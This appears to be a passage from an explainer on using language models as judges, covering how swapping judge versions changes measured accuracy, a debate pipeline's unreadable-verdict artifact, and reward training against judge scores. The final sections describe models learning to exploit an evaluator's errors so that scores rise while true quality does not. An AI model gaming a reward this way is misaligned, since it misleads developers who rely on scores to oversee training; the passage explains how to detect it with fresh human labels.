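Replacing the judge can change the results even if the texts stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on four datasets. Of 18 upgrades from one version to the next, only two brought a statistically significant gain. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the second smallest, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM's test, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge was best on all four datasets.

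The other upgrades may have had effects too small for the study to detect. Even if two judges are equally accurate, one may be more lenient, so the old correction can be wrong for the new judge. The human labels are still valid, so the user only has to run the new judge on the same labelled texts and recalculate the correction.

The program that runs a judge can matter as much as the judge. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 points. But the program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so some of the gain may have come from fixing unreadable replies. They recommend saving every raw reply and reporting how many the program could not read.

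### When the evaluator becomes a training reward

Training a model on an evaluator's scores changes the texts that the evaluator judges. Suppose each score is the sum of a text's true quality and a random error, each with a variance of 1. Among texts that score 2 points above average, the expected quality is only 1 point above average, and the other point is error. A model trained to raise its score learns to write more high-scoring texts, either by improving their quality or by exploiting the evaluator's errors, and training rewards both equally.

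Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge's agreement with a stronger judge on a fixed test set did not predict how well it would work as a reward. As training went on, the models' answers changed until the judges' scores became misleading. In some cases, scores from the stronger judge and from another judge not used in training became misleading too. Giving the judges rubrics improved their agreement on the fixed test set but did not prevent the problem.

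Labels collected before training cannot correct for this, because they cover answers that the model no longer writes. Developers therefore need people to label a fresh random sample of answers at intervals during training. If the evaluator's average keeps rising while the human average does not, the model is probably exploiting the evaluator's errors. With 200 labels each time and a standard deviation of 0.45, the gap between the two averages would have to grow by about 9 points between checks for developers to be confident that the change was not due to chance.
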